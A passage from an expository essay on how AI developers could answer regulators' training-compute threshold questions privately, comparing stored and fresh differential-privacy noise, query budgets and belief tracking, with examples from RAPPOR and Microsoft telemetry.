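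This suits a developer that attests every month while its largest run grows towards 10^26 FLOP, since it will answer "not above" many times and then "above" once. But the noise makes the "above" answer unreliable. To disguise differences of 10% at ε = 1, the developer would need noise that typically changes the monthly figure by a factor of about 1.5, on top of the noise in the threshold. At fourfold annual growth, that is more than three months' growth. The first "above" would usually come before the real crossing, because each earlier month adds another chance that noise pushes the figure over the threshold. Disguising twofold differences would take about seven times as much noise on the logarithmic scale.

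### Fresh noise and stored noise

If each answer has fresh noise, a verifier can average the noise out by repeating the question. At ε = 1, the verifier receives the answer "above" about 73 times in 100 when the true answer is "above", and about 27 times in 100 when it is "not above". A verifier that goes by the majority is wrong 6.5% of the time after nine answers and 0.7% after 25. If the developer instead adds the noise to the compute figure before comparing it with the threshold, the frequency of each answer also shows how far the figure is from the threshold, as it did with repeated capability tests.

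A developer can prevent this by drawing the noise once, storing it and giving the same answer every time. Google's RAPPOR, a system for collecting statistics from web browsers that Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova described in 2014, does this for each user. The browser encodes a fact, such as the user's home page, as a string of bits. It randomises each bit once, stores the result, and adds fresh noise to the stored bits in every report. Someone who collected a thousand reports could average away the fresh noise, but would recover only the stored bits, some of which are false. The fresh noise is meant to stop observers from using an unchanging string to track the user.

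Stored noise protects less well when the true value keeps changing, because each new value needs a new draw. Microsoft faced this problem when it collected data on how long people used Windows apps each day. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes a system that rounds each day's figure to one of a few widely spaced values before it looks up a stored noisy bit. Each device uses its own random offset to decide when to round up, so small daily changes usually give the same rounded value and the same bit. A lasting change in habits can still produce a new bit, and the date the bit changes may be informative.

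For a finished training run, a developer could draw one noisy compute figure, commit to it and answer every threshold question from it. A verifier that asked a thousand questions would learn the noisy figure exactly but would still know the true one only roughly. However, reusing the same noise makes any error permanent, because further questions cannot correct it. Suppose the noise typically changes the figure by a factor of two, which is enough to disguise differences of that size at ε = 1. A run of 3.8×10^25 FLOP would then have a 12% chance of being recorded as above 10^26 FLOP. A company that trains many runs of similar size would also need a new draw for each run, so an observer could average the noisy figures to estimate the usual size.

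### Choosing a method

The three methods limit different things, and each can fail in its own way.

| | Budget | Belief tracking | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | how many times better a guess can become | how certain an observer can become | how far the answers can shift an observer's odds |
| How it can fail to protect | a few answers are enough for an observer who already knows a lot | the observer knows more than the software assumes | the total grows with each fresh answer |
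| Cost to the verifier | no answers after the budget runs out | refusals, sometimes on important questions | false answers |
| What the verifier has to trust | the count of past questions | the transcript and the assumed starting belief | the source of the noise |

Noise is the worst choice for a regulator applying a legal threshold, because the regulator needs a true answer about each company. After a refusal, the regulator at least knows that it has to find out some other way. Exact answers on the legal thresholds, with belief tracking for any other questions, would give the regulator what it needs while limiting what else it could learn. Noise suits surveys of large groups, such as thousands of companies that rent chips, where nobody will act on a single answer.

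The developer can run a budget or a belief tracker itself, and a simulatable rule lets the verifier check every refusal. The verifier needs the full transcript for this, including questions from other verifiers. Otherwise a developer could have a friendly organisation use up the budget with harmless questions, then truthfully tell the regulator that it had no answers left. But the full transcript would also show each verifier everyone else's answers. A neutral registry could avoid this by keeping the transcript and confirming each refusal. The registry would never hold the compute figure, but after enough questions it too could estimate that figure closely.
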